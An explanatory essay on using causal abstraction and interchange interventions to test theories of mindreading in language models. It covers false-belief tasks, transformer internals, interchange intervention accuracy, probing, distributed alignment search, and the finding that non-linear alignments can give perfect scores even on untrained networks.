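# Testing theories of mindreading in language models by causal abstraction and interchange interventions

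## The theories of mindreading and the networks on which they are tested

Mindreading, which psychologists also call theory of mind, is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana, believes that there are none at home and believes that the grocery store still has some. Someone who knows this can explain why he has just left the house, predict where he is heading and arrange to meet him there. Hardly anyone disputes that people do this routinely, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about how. The modern debate dates from 1986 and has been hard to settle, partly because the process happens inside the head and experimenters usually see only the resulting answer.

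Theories of mindreading can now be tested on language models as well as on people. Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and they can answer many of the questions psychologists ask children about what a character in a story believes. Unlike with a child, a researcher can stop a network partway through its computation, replace one internal state with another and see whether the answer changes. In the framework of causal abstraction, the researcher writes an account of mindreading as a small causal model, then swaps internal states between two runs of the network (an interchange intervention) and checks whether the answers change as the model predicts. The results are evidence about the network and can't establish whether people work the same way. The accounts themselves came from work on people, mostly small children, and one experiment strongly influenced them.

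### The false-belief task

When someone's beliefs are true, a child can predict what that person will do from the facts alone, without considering the beliefs. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner therefore wrote a story in which a character has a false belief. Maxi's mother puts his chocolate in one cupboard, then moves it to another while he is away. Children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

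Wimmer and Perner told two stories of this form to children between three and nine. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, against 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Forgetting explains little of this, because four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original place in only about 20% of cases. In the next part of the stories, the protagonist wanted either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had correctly said where the protagonist would search were also right 85% of the time here, saying that he would send the rival to the new place and the friend to the original one. The question about the rival is harder than it looks, because the object really is in the new place and the child has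 to see that the lie will, by accident, be true.

Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the story so that children with autism could follow it, and Bloom and German (2000) describe this simplified version as the standard one. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child says where Sally will look for it when she returns. The Sally-Anne story and others like it are false-belief tasks, in which an agent misses a change and a question follows about what the agent believes or will do.

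Younger children consistently answer these tasks by naming the place where the object really is, then shift to consistently correct answers in the preschool years. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this shift as worldwide, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) advises some caution, since most of the research on how these abilities develop has used children from Western, industrialised societies. The younger children's consistent errors show that they are following a procedure, though the wrong one for the question, because a child who guessed would be right about half the time.

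Failure on the false-belief task is harder to interpret. Bloom and German point out that the task is difficult even for a child who already understands that beliefs can be false. The child must follow two characters through a story, realise that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, and remember both where it was and where it is now. A mistake in any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer as having no concept of belief.

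### Accounts of the process

Theory-theory is the view that a mindreader applies a body of knowledge about how mental states arise, combine and cause behaviour. The idea goes back to a story Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956, in which our ancestors could talk only about behaviour until one of them, Jones, began to explain what people did by positing inner episodes modelled on speech. On this view, a mindreader predicts what Sally will do by first working out what she believes. She saw the marble go into the basket and did not see it leave, and people go on believing what they saw until they learn otherwise, so she believes that the marble is in the basket. She wants the marble, and people look for what they want where they believe it to be, so she will look in the basket. The mindreader need not be aware of these steps, and the knowledge need not take the form of sentences. Peter Godfrey-Smith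 and Heidi Maibom have argued that it is more like a model, a structure whose parts correspond to beliefs, desires and actions. This is perhaps the easiest version to imagine inside a neural network.

Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children build it as scientists build theories, by collecting evidence and revising, and that most children add the concept of false belief at around four. Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, posits an innate, specialised mechanism, which he calls ToMM. It computes descriptions with four parts: an agent, an attitude, an anchor in the real situation, and a description that the agent takes to be true or pretends to be true. When a mother talks into a banana, her two-year-old computes that mother (agent) pretends (attitude) of the banana (anchor) that "it is a telephone" (description).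 With "believes" in place of "pretends", the same format works for Sally and her marble. Leslie (2000) argued that children could not get the concept of belief from a theory about beliefs, since they need the concept before they can hold the theory. This dispute is about development and matters less for the finished mindreader. Whether a child built the machinery or was born with it, there should be a state that stands for what Sally believes somewhere between hearing the story and giving the answer.

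Simulation theorists start from the idea that a mindreader already has a working example of a mind. Stich and Nichols (1992) argue against this view in *Folk Psychology*, but they explain it clearly with an analogy. An engineer can predict how a new plane will fly by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by testing a model in a wind tunnel, and mindreading by simulation is like the wind tunnel test. A person's decision-making system normally takes in that person's own beliefs and desires and passes its decisions to the systems that control action. To simulate someone else, the mindreader disconnects it from action, feeds it pretend beliefs and desires, and treats the resulting decision as a prediction. To predict where Sally will look for her marble, the mindreader pretends to have left a marble in the basket and to want it back, then decides where to look, without using any principle about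 how beliefs lead to searching. Robert Gordon proposed this account in 1986, and in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025) he still defends it against the idea that mindreading relies on an implicit body of knowledge.

Defenders of simulation theory differ over what turns a pretend decision into a judgement about Sally. Alvin Goldman's version, in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*, has three stages: the mindreader runs the simulation, introspects the resulting state and classifies it as a belief or a decision, and then attributes a state of that type to the other person. Gordon's version doesn't use introspection. The mindreader pretends to *be* Sally, asks from within the pretence where the marble is, and takes the answer to be what Sally believes. Heal (2009), in *Replication and Functionalism*, first published in 1986, contrasts a "functional" strategy for understanding others with a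 "replicative" one and argues that people use the replicative one. She has also maintained that simulation's place in our understanding of other people is an a priori truth, which would mean that experiments could not test it. It can be tested only if it is an ordinary question for cognitive science, as Goldman takes it to be.

Neither simulation theorists nor theory theorists have to claim that their account explains all mindreading. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, who are simulation theorists, grant that if you know that Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, you can infer that he is happy without simulating anybody. Stich and Nichols, from the other camp, called simulation theory "very implausible indeed" in 1992, but in their 2003 book *Mindreading* they explained a good part of mindreading by simulation. On their account, the mindreader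 begins by assuming that other people share his or her beliefs, and then corrects for the differences. Many of the corrections come from stored information about perception (Sally was outside, so she did not see the move). The mindreader uses simulation to predict what Sally will infer from her beliefs, or how she will try to get what she wants, by running his or her own inference and planning systems on her behalf. Because this hybrid account uses theory for some steps and simulation for others, a test has to examine each step separately.

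Puzzling results with infants and chimpanzees led researchers to the remaining accounts, which do without a full concept of belief. In wordless versions of the false-belief task, infants of 15 months, and in one study 13 months, behave as if they expect an agent to act on a false belief, years before they can pass the spoken version. Chimpanzees do badly on non-verbal false-belief tasks but have complex social lives. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk suggested that apes may rely on knowledge of behaviour. For example, an animal that has learned that others go to where they last saw food doesn't need any idea of what they believe. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that humans have two systems. The earlier one is fast but limited, and tracks something simpler than belief, roughly which object an agent has encountered and where. The later one is flexible, handles beliefs themselves,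 and typically develops at around age three or four. Cecilia Heyes argued that some apparent mindreading is "submentalizing", in which general-purpose processes such as attention and memory produce the right behaviour without representing anyone's mind.

These authors can all accept that human adults attribute beliefs. Apperly and Butterfill keep the full system alongside the minimal one, and Heyes thinks that mindreading proper exists and that people learn it from their culture, much as they learn to read. We can't assume the same of a language model, which might have a belief variable or nothing like one.

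### Why right answers do not settle it

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a cognitive capacity. The top level is the function the system computes from inputs to outputs. The middle level is the algorithm, the steps by which the system computes that function. The bottom level is the physical machinery that carries out the steps. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and an algorithm can run on brains or on silicon.

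The false-belief task fixes a function from stories to locations, and everyone agrees on which location is correct. The theories differ on the algorithm that computes it. The rule "people look for a thing where they last saw it" gives the basket if Sally missed the move from the basket to the box, and the box if she watched through the window. A theory-theorist's chain of inferences gives the same two answers, and so does pretending to be Sally, so a perfect score on stories of this kind supports all three accounts equally.

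Harder stories help up to a point. If Anne telephones Sally to confess, the simple rule fails because Sally will now look in the box, although she last saw the marble in the basket. A defender of behaviour rules can reply with a longer rule that covers telephone calls. In animal research, the "logical problem" is that evidence of mindreading can always be redescribed in terms that involve none. Mistaken predictions are more informative than correct ones. Shaun Nichols, together with Stich, Leslie and Klein, argued that if people mispredict others because they hold false or incomplete ideas about how minds work, they must be relying on those ideas, which counts against simulation. A simulationist can reply that perhaps the decision system ran well but the pretend inputs were wrong. Both accounts fit the same wrong prediction, but they differ about the steps between the input and the prediction.

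Simulation theory also makes a claim that no list of answers could express, because it concerns the machinery. In the working definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, a simulated state must resemble the real thing and must also come from reusing the same kind of mechanism that produces the real thing. The entry has a nice case, Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who produces a mental image of a yellow banana by calculating from her detailed knowledge of vision. An ordinary person produces a similar image by running the visual system without any banana present. The ordinary person is simulating and Rosanna is not. (Philosophers have worried that theory and simulation may collapse into one on a loose enough reading, and an emphasis on reuse is one way to hold them apart.)

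Answers are even weaker evidence of the underlying process in language models than in children. In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on classic false-belief stories. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, which still required inferring a false belief, and performance dropped sharply. Millière and Buckner (2024) draw a lesson about tests from these results in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The training text of such a model almost certainly contains false-belief tasks with their solutions, so the use of memorised patterns is another candidate algorithm, one that hardly arises for a four-year-old. They add that better scores would not remove the difficulty, because psychologists treat a child's pass as evidence of mindreading only given certain assumptions about how children's minds work.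 Errors are not conclusive either, since a network could have the capacity for mindreading and fail to show it, just as people with a good grasp of grammar still garble sentences when memory or attention fails.

The evidence has to come from the steps between input and output. Each theory can be written as a causal model with its own intermediate variables, and researchers can read and overwrite a network's intermediate states, which they can't do with a child's.

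### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and computes a probability for every possible next token. "Sally puts the marble in the basket" is about seven tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in a large model, and from then on works only with vectors.

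These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position, a layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, information that an early layer writes can remain there for a much later layer to use.

Each layer has attention heads and a small feed-forward network. The attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a vector called the query and compares it with a vector called the key at that position and at every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's position. For example, a head might copy information about the basket from the first sentence of the story to the question at the end. The feed-forward network transforms the information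 at each position separately.

In these models, attention lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. When the model processes "basket" in the first sentence, nothing at that position, at any layer, can reflect Anne's moving the marble three sentences later. Any representation of Sally's *false* belief must therefore be at a later position, after the text that establishes the move and Sally's absence. At the final position, after the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. If the text ends "Sally will look for the marble in the", a model that solves the task gives "basket" a higher probability than "box".

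The weights of a network are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whichever story the model reads. The activations are the numbers that the network computes on a particular input, including the residual stream and the output of every attention head. If a network represents what Sally believes, the representation is a pattern in its activations, and it should differ between the story in which she sees the move and the one in which she does not. A network that simulates would reuse the same weights, answering "where will Sally look?" with the heads and layers that it uses to answer "where is the marble?" but running them on different activations.

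## How an interchange intervention tests an algorithm

Eight short stories are enough to show how the test works. All of them are versions of Sally and her marble, and they differ in three yes-or-no respects. L is the place where the marble starts, 0 for the basket and 1 for the box. M is 1 if Anne moves the marble to the other container and 0 if she leaves it where it is. S is 1 if Sally is watching through the window and 0 if she is out of sight. (S has a value even when nothing moves, since Sally can watch Anne do nothing.)

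The marble ends up in L xor M. Xor (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so a move flips the marble's place. Sally's belief flips only if the marble was moved and she saw the move, so the correct answer to where she will look is B = L xor (M and S).

| L (start) | M (moved) | S (Sally watching) | Where the marble is | B (where Sally thinks it is) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | basket | basket |
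| 0 | 0 | 1 | basket | basket |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | box | basket |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | box | box |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | box | box |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | box | box |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | basket | box |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | basket | basket |

Sally's belief about where the marble is differs from reality in only two of the eight stories, when Anne moves the marble while Sally is out of sight. A network that ignored Sally and always gave the marble's real location would still get six of the eight right.

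### Swapping a value in the high-level model

The formula for B supplies most of a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. In the high-level model, which states the hypothesised algorithm, L, M and S are inputs, B is an intermediate variable whose mechanism is L xor (M and S), and the answer is an output variable whose mechanism copies B. A neural network is also a causal model, with far more variables. Its activations are the variables, and its weights and architecture determine the mechanisms.

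A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of a variable with a constant and leaves all the other mechanisms alone. If someone sets B to 1 in the high-level model, the answer is "box" whatever happened in the story. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention in which the constant comes from another run of the same model. It needs two inputs, an original input for the model to process and a counterfactual input to supply the value. (Much of the literature uses "base" and "source" for these.)

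Suppose that in the original story the marble starts in the basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Then B = 0 xor (1 and 0) = 0, and the answer is "basket". The counterfactual story is the same except that Sally watches, so B = 0 xor (1 and 1) = 1. To swap B, a researcher runs the model on the original story with B set to 1, its value in the counterfactual story, and leaves L, M and S unchanged. The answer copies B, so the model now answers "box", even though Sally never saw the marble go there. If the network works the way the model describes, it should give the same wrong answer when a researcher performs the corresponding swap inside it.

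### The same swap in a network

A network has no variable labelled B, so the researcher has to guess where one might be. An alignment assigns each high-level variable to a set of the network's variables, such as the residual stream at one token position after one layer, and leaves the rest of the network unassigned. It also needs a mapping from activation patterns to high-level values. The researcher doesn't have to write this mapping by hand, because if B is 1 in a story, whatever pattern the network has at the chosen place while processing that story counts as a 1.

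If two stories produce the same pattern at the chosen place but differ in B, no consistent dictionary exists and the hypothesis fails for that place. A pattern that no story produces has no entry in the dictionary, so a researcher who inserts an invented vector can conclude nothing about B. The test therefore uses values from real runs.

Call the chosen place P. The researcher runs the network on the counterfactual story and records the activations at P. Then the network runs on the original story, but when the computation reaches P, the researcher overwrites the activations there with the recorded ones and lets the remaining layers carry on. Write N for the network, H for the high-level model, o for the original input and c for the counterfactual input. The hypothesis is that

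N(o; P ← c) = H(o; B ← c)

The left side is the network's answer to o with P fixed at its activations on c. The right side is the high-level model's answer to o with B fixed at its value on c. If the two sides agree for every choice of o and c, then each change to B in the high-level model has a counterpart at P in the network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces this equation with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum somewhere, and then adds z. It should output 6 for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 15 for the inputs 4, 5, 6. If the stored sum from the second run replaces the one in the first, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Neither original problem has 12 as its answer, so a network that outputs 12 must have combined the sum from the second problem with the last digit of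 the first, at the hypothesized point.

Swapping B is a less demanding test. The algorithm's answer is a copy of B, so the predicted answer after a swap is always the correct answer to the counterfactual story. In any network that gets all eight stories right, the residual stream at the final position after the last layer would pass this test perfectly, because it already carries the finished answer. A success with B is therefore stronger evidence the further P is from the output.

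Adding a variable earlier in the computation also gives a harder test. The new variable, K = M and S, is 1 when Sally has seen a move, and B is computed as L xor K. In one example, the marble in the original story starts in the basket and stays there with nobody watching. In the counterfactual story, it starts in the box and Anne moves it to the basket in front of Sally. The correct answer to both is "basket", but with K from the counterfactual story and L from the original, the algorithm gives 0 xor 1, which is "box". For 12 of the 64 ordered pairs of the eight stories, replacing K in this way gives a predicted answer that is wrong for both stories.

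### Exact abstraction, approximate abstraction and a score of 50%

Under a given alignment, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network if two procedures produce the same high-level values for every intervention that the alignment covers. The first is to intervene in the network, let it run and translate the resulting activations into high-level values. The second is to translate the intervention first and run the high-level model with it.

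In very small networks, researchers can check every possible intervention. In the general theory, Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right output is True if both pairs match or neither does. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable for each pair, which records whether its two shapes are the same. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so each variable can be swapped alone in 6,561 ways, and both can be swapped from separate inputs in 531,441 ways. They built a network by hand to follow this algorithm and confirmed with code that the two models agree under every intervention. When they trained a network on the task instead, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the same algorithm.

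Even an exact result holds only for the inputs in the test. A LessWrong post about a small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability gives an example with two binary inputs that always take the same value. A simplified model can meet the formal definition on those inputs and still give wrong predictions when the two inputs differ. The post argues that this matters even if the inputs never do differ, because people want to understand an algorithm partly to predict what it will do in new cases. The eight stories would have the same problem if the two false-belief stories were left out. B would then always match the marble's real location, so a place in the network that held only that location would pass every test for Sally's belief.

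Trained networks rarely match a high-level model perfectly, so researchers test for approximate abstraction. They choose a measure of how close two outcomes are, a probability distribution over the interventions, and a statistic to summarize the results. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the simplest choice. Each swap scores 1 if the network's answer matches the high-level model's and 0 if it does not, and IIA is the average. When the original and counterfactual inputs are the same, as in 8 of the 64 pairs here, the swap changes nothing and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

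The average can make a useless alignment look good. B is 0 in four of the stories and 1 in the other four, so it has the same value in both members of 4 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 32 of the 64 pairs. In these pairs, the high-level model predicts that the swap will not change the answer. If the network never uses P, swaps there do nothing, so a network that gets all the stories right will match the prediction in those 32 pairs and miss it in the other 32, giving an IIA of 50%. This baseline depends on the variable. K is 1 in only two of the eight stories, so it agrees in 6 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 40 pairs, and a swap that does nothing scores 62.5%. An IIA of 60% would therefore be slightly above the baseline for B but slightly below it for K.

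The remedy is to report results separately for the pairs on which the answer should change, which Geiger and colleagues called "impactful" pairs in 2021. An unused place scores zero on them. The remaining pairs are still worth running because they can show that a place carries the wrong information. If P holds only L, the marble's starting place, and the network computes the effect of the move elsewhere, swaps at P will change the answer in 12 of the 32 pairs where it should stay the same.

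Intermediate scores are hard to interpret even with this precaution. The place that holds only L matches the predictions for B in 40 of the 64 pairs, and in 20 of the 32 where the answer should change. Both rates are 62.5%, well above the score for an unused place, although nothing at P represents what Sally believes. A researcher who saw this score might conclude that the network has a rough version of the belief variable, when P holds a different variable correlated with it. It helps to check which pairs fail. Here, they are exactly those where K differs between the two stories.

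In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues handled partial success differently, by looking for the largest set of examples on which the abstraction was exact. Their networks did natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were like "every baker eats no bread", and the high-level model computed the relation between matching phrases before the relation between whole sentences. They took 1,000 examples that the network got right, ran the swap on all million ordered pairs, and kept the largest group in which every pair succeeded in both directions and at least one pair should have changed the answer. For BERT, a fairly early transformer that scored 88% on the hard version of the task, they found groups of a significant size for almost all intermediate steps. The groups were much smaller for an LSTM, an older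 type of network that scored 46%.

So the network that did better on the task also had more of the hypothesised structure, but a network can be accurate without having much of that structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports both IIA and ordinary accuracy on the same inference task. One version of BERT was trained with extra examples designed around the high-level model, and it had excellent accuracy but very low IIA. The extra examples could change only the network's inputs and target answers, and it evidently learned to get the answers right in a different way from the high-level model.

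### What probing and causal mediation leave open

Probing is an older way to look for a variable, and it takes less work. A researcher records the network's activations on many stories and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict B from them. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain information about Sally's belief. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would think that the pond represents the word, because nothing in the pond uses that information.

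Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which this happens. It has three internal units and adds three digits. The first unit computes x + y, the second x + y + z, and the third is just z. Only the second has any connection to the output. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y perfectly, so it would seem to confirm that the network adds in two steps. But if a researcher swaps the first unit from 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3, the answer stays at 6 instead of changing to 12. (Sums of two digits coincide much less often than two-valued beliefs do, so this idle unit would have an IIA of only 6.7% over all pairs of inputs.)

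They found a similar but smaller gap between probes and swaps in BERT. Probes could recover the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every place tested, while swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. Correcting for how much the probes could learn by themselves made little difference. Language models probably encode much information about a story that they don't use to answer a given question, so probes for belief should succeed in more places than swaps do.

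Whether a state represents something or merely carries information about it is partly a philosophical question. Millière and Buckner give three conditions that mainstream theories impose: the state must carry information about the thing, influence behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and be capable of being wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. In a false-belief task, being wrong means being wrong about what Sally believes. A state that stands for "Sally thinks it's in the basket" is correct if Sally thinks so, even though she is mistaken, but it would be wrong if she had seen the move. A successful swap puts the network into such a wrong state, and the network then gives the answer that fits it.

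Causal mediation analysis intervenes on the network. It changes the input in a way that changes the output, then measures how much of that effect passes through an intermediate component. Millière and Buckner describe a typical case, in which a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". If a researcher copies one component's activations from the France run into the Germany run and the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries whatever makes the difference between the two answers. This could be the country, the capital, or an instruction to produce the word "Paris", and the swap alone doesn't show which.

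In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues treat complete mediation as a special case of causal abstraction in which the high-level model is a chain of input, mediator and output. The mediator's values are the activations. Such a model specifies that the input affects the output only through the mediator, but not what the activations represent. A model that includes B or K also specifies what they represent, so it can be wrong in more ways. Suppose that changing whether Sally watches changes the answer, and that P mediates the whole effect. P might hold K or B. Swapping P's activations between the two stories whose answer is "basket" can distinguish these possibilities, because the swap should change the answer to "box" if P holds K and change nothing if P holds B. A researcher looking only for what carries a difference in answers might never try this pair, because both stories have the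 same answer.

### From swapped vectors to a general theory

The mathematics of causal abstraction is older than its use on language models. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces it to a 2017 paper by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, whose motivating example was cholesterol. Experiments seemed to show that raising total cholesterol both increased and decreased the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which affect the risk differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which one rises. A high-level variable is legitimate only if every low-level way of setting it to a given value has the same effect. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern then developed a version in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own cluster of low-level variables.

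The experimental work began in 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models. In the same year, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts swapped internal vectors between inputs to find out how a network stores and uses lexical entailment, the relation that lets one infer "dog" from "poodle". The 2021 paper combined these swaps with the formal theory, so that a researcher could state in advance what each swap should do. The general theory followed as a preprint in 2023, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research published it as *Causal Abstraction* in 2025.

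Much of what the general theory adds concerns kinds of intervention. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, while a soft intervention replaces it with another function, so that the variable still responds to its causes but by a different rule. The most general kind, which Geiger and colleagues call an interventional, turns the old mechanisms into new ones. In their example, X is a digit and Y is true when X is greater than 5. A hard intervention might set Y to true, a soft one might make Y true when X is 5 or less, and an interventional might negate whatever rule Y currently follows. The last two have the same effect when applied once. If each is applied twice, the soft intervention leaves Y with the rule "5 or less", while the interventional restores the original rule because the second negation undoes the first.

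This generality is useful partly because the variables in a network often overlap. For example, an edit might set the tens digit of a number to 0 and leave the other digits alone, so that 472 becomes 402 and 385 becomes 305. Replacing the whole number with a constant would overwrite every digit, so the edit has to depend on what the old mechanism would have produced. Setting the tens and then the hundreds gives the same result as setting them in the opposite order, and if one sets the tens twice, only the second setting counts. Hard interventions on separate variables have the same two properties, so we can treat the digits as separate variables. Information in a residual stream is often similarly mixed, spread over many numbers that also carry other things. B may occupy one subspace of the vector, which a researcher can swap while leaving the rest in place. Distributed alignment search is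 a method for learning that subspace.

The other use is to change a rule deliberately, which is called a mechanism intervention. In the running example, one could replace the mechanism L xor (M and S) with L xor M, so that Sally learns of every move whether or not she is watching. A swap changes the value of B in a single run, whereas the new rule applies to all eight stories and changes the answer only in the two false-belief stories. In a network, the equivalent would be to alter the components that compute B, for instance by cutting off the attention heads that bring in information about whether Sally was watching.

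Mechanism interventions can help test simulation theory's claim that a network reuses its own reasoning, because they change the network's machinery, which swapping a value leaves intact. If the network does reuse its reasoning, damaging the shared part should affect its answers about both where the marble is and where Sally will look.

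## Finding a variable inside the network, and finding one that is not there

Researchers have to find Sally's belief inside a network before they can swap it. In a model with 40 layers, a story of 100 tokens produces 4,000 residual-stream vectors, each with several thousand numbers, and the belief might take up a small part of one of them. Researchers usually swap whole vectors first to find the right layer and token, then train a finer search to find the part of the vector that matters. The training is risky because it adjusts the alignment until the swaps succeed, and a flexible enough alignment can make them succeed even in a network that has learned nothing.

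### Whole vectors, masks and rotations

Swapping whole vectors needs no training. The researcher picks one layer and one token position, swaps the residual stream there for many pairs of stories, records the IIA, and repeats this for other layers and positions. The pairs usually come from one template so that their tokens line up. This gives a grid of scores with a row for each layer and a column for each token. For B, the interesting cells come after the text has established the move and whether Sally saw it, but well before the last layer at the final position, where the swap succeeds in any accurate network.

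A whole-vector swap replaces everything the vector holds, which may include the marble's real location as well as Sally's belief. To narrow the search, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses desiderata-based component masking. The method records the residual stream on many inputs and applies singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to get a set of perpendicular directions that describe how the recorded vectors vary. The study works with 500 of them. A mask gives each direction a weight between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (swap it), and the chosen directions define a projection matrix W, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them. If h_o and h_c are the vectors from the original and counterfactual stories, the network continues its run with

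h_new = h_o + W(h_c − h_o)

Nobody can try every subset of 500 directions, so gradient descent adjusts the mask while the network's own weights stay fixed. It minimises

loss = −(logit of the answer that the high-level model predicts) + λ × (sum of the mask weights)

A logit is the network's raw score for a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The second term adds a penalty λ for each direction in the mask, which keeps the mask small. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies and colleagues (2023) used such masks on whole network components. They rounded the weights to 0 or 1 after training and found that this usually made little difference. The directions need not come from singular value decomposition. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also learns masks over the individual numbers in a vector and over the features of a sparse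 autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features.

A mask can select only from the directions it starts with, and B may not lie along any of them. Suppose two of the numbers in a vector are L + B and L − B, with −1 for the basket and 1 for the box. Swapping either number disturbs both variables. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new coordinate depends only on L and the other only on B. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of this kind.

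The researcher first decides how many dimensions, r, to give the variable. DAS multiplies h_o and h_c by a rotation matrix R, replaces the first r coordinates of the rotated original with those of the rotated counterfactual, and then undoes the rotation so that the next layer receives an ordinary vector. The network finishes its run. The target y is the answer that the high-level model gives after the same swap, H(o; B ← c), and training changes R, and nothing else, to minimise

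loss = −Σ log p(y | o, first r rotated coordinates ← c)

where the sum runs over many pairs of stories. The other coordinates belong to other variables in the high-level model or, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) sets out, to a leftover subspace that should not matter for the behaviour. In the original method the researcher has to find a good value of r by trial. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it by making the boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates adjustable.

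The extra freedom helps. *RAVEL* (2024) scores methods on how well they can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. On one of its two tests, whole-vector swaps scored 40.5%, learned masks 52.2% and DAS 56.5%.

In the first DAS experiments, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a perfect alignment for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another. But they could split the aligned subspace into parts that recorded which words were present, so the network may not have computed entailment there. Something similar could easily happen with B. If a subspace holds L, M and S, and later layers compute the belief from them, swapping all three produces exactly the answers that swapping B would.

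### Perfect scores from untrained networks

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any such map can be used, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs. Passing the test then doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

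The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, which holds for text. Two different inputs must never produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of a randomly initialised transformer, ignoring numerical rounding. At every layer, each possible answer must have some activation vector that gives it a higher score than any other answer. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer. It must also get the task right.

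The proof works because, under the second assumption, the activations at every layer identify the whole story, so a complicated enough map can compute B from them even if the network never does. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no real story produces, and the map has to convert it back into an activation vector. Infinitely many vectors lead to each answer, so the map can pick one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map can thus carry out the algorithm itself when the network does not.

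Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. Because the theorem doesn't show that such a map can be learned from data, they tried to learn one. They compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, the linear maps of DAS, and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear.

Their first task was the matching task with two pairs, here with vectors in place of shapes. A small three-layer network solved it with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the IIA for the variables "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher would normally use such a fall to locate where the network uses these variables. With non-linear maps, however, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights. But when the hypothesised variable was a copy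 of the first input vector, IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map, although further experiments suggested that the information was there and the map was too small.

The second task, indirect object identification, used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In this task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn at about training step 3,000, and the most complex map scored nearly perfectly both before and after that. IIA with linear maps followed the model's accuracy much more closely but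 sometimes exceeded it, so even a rotation may learn a little of the task by itself.

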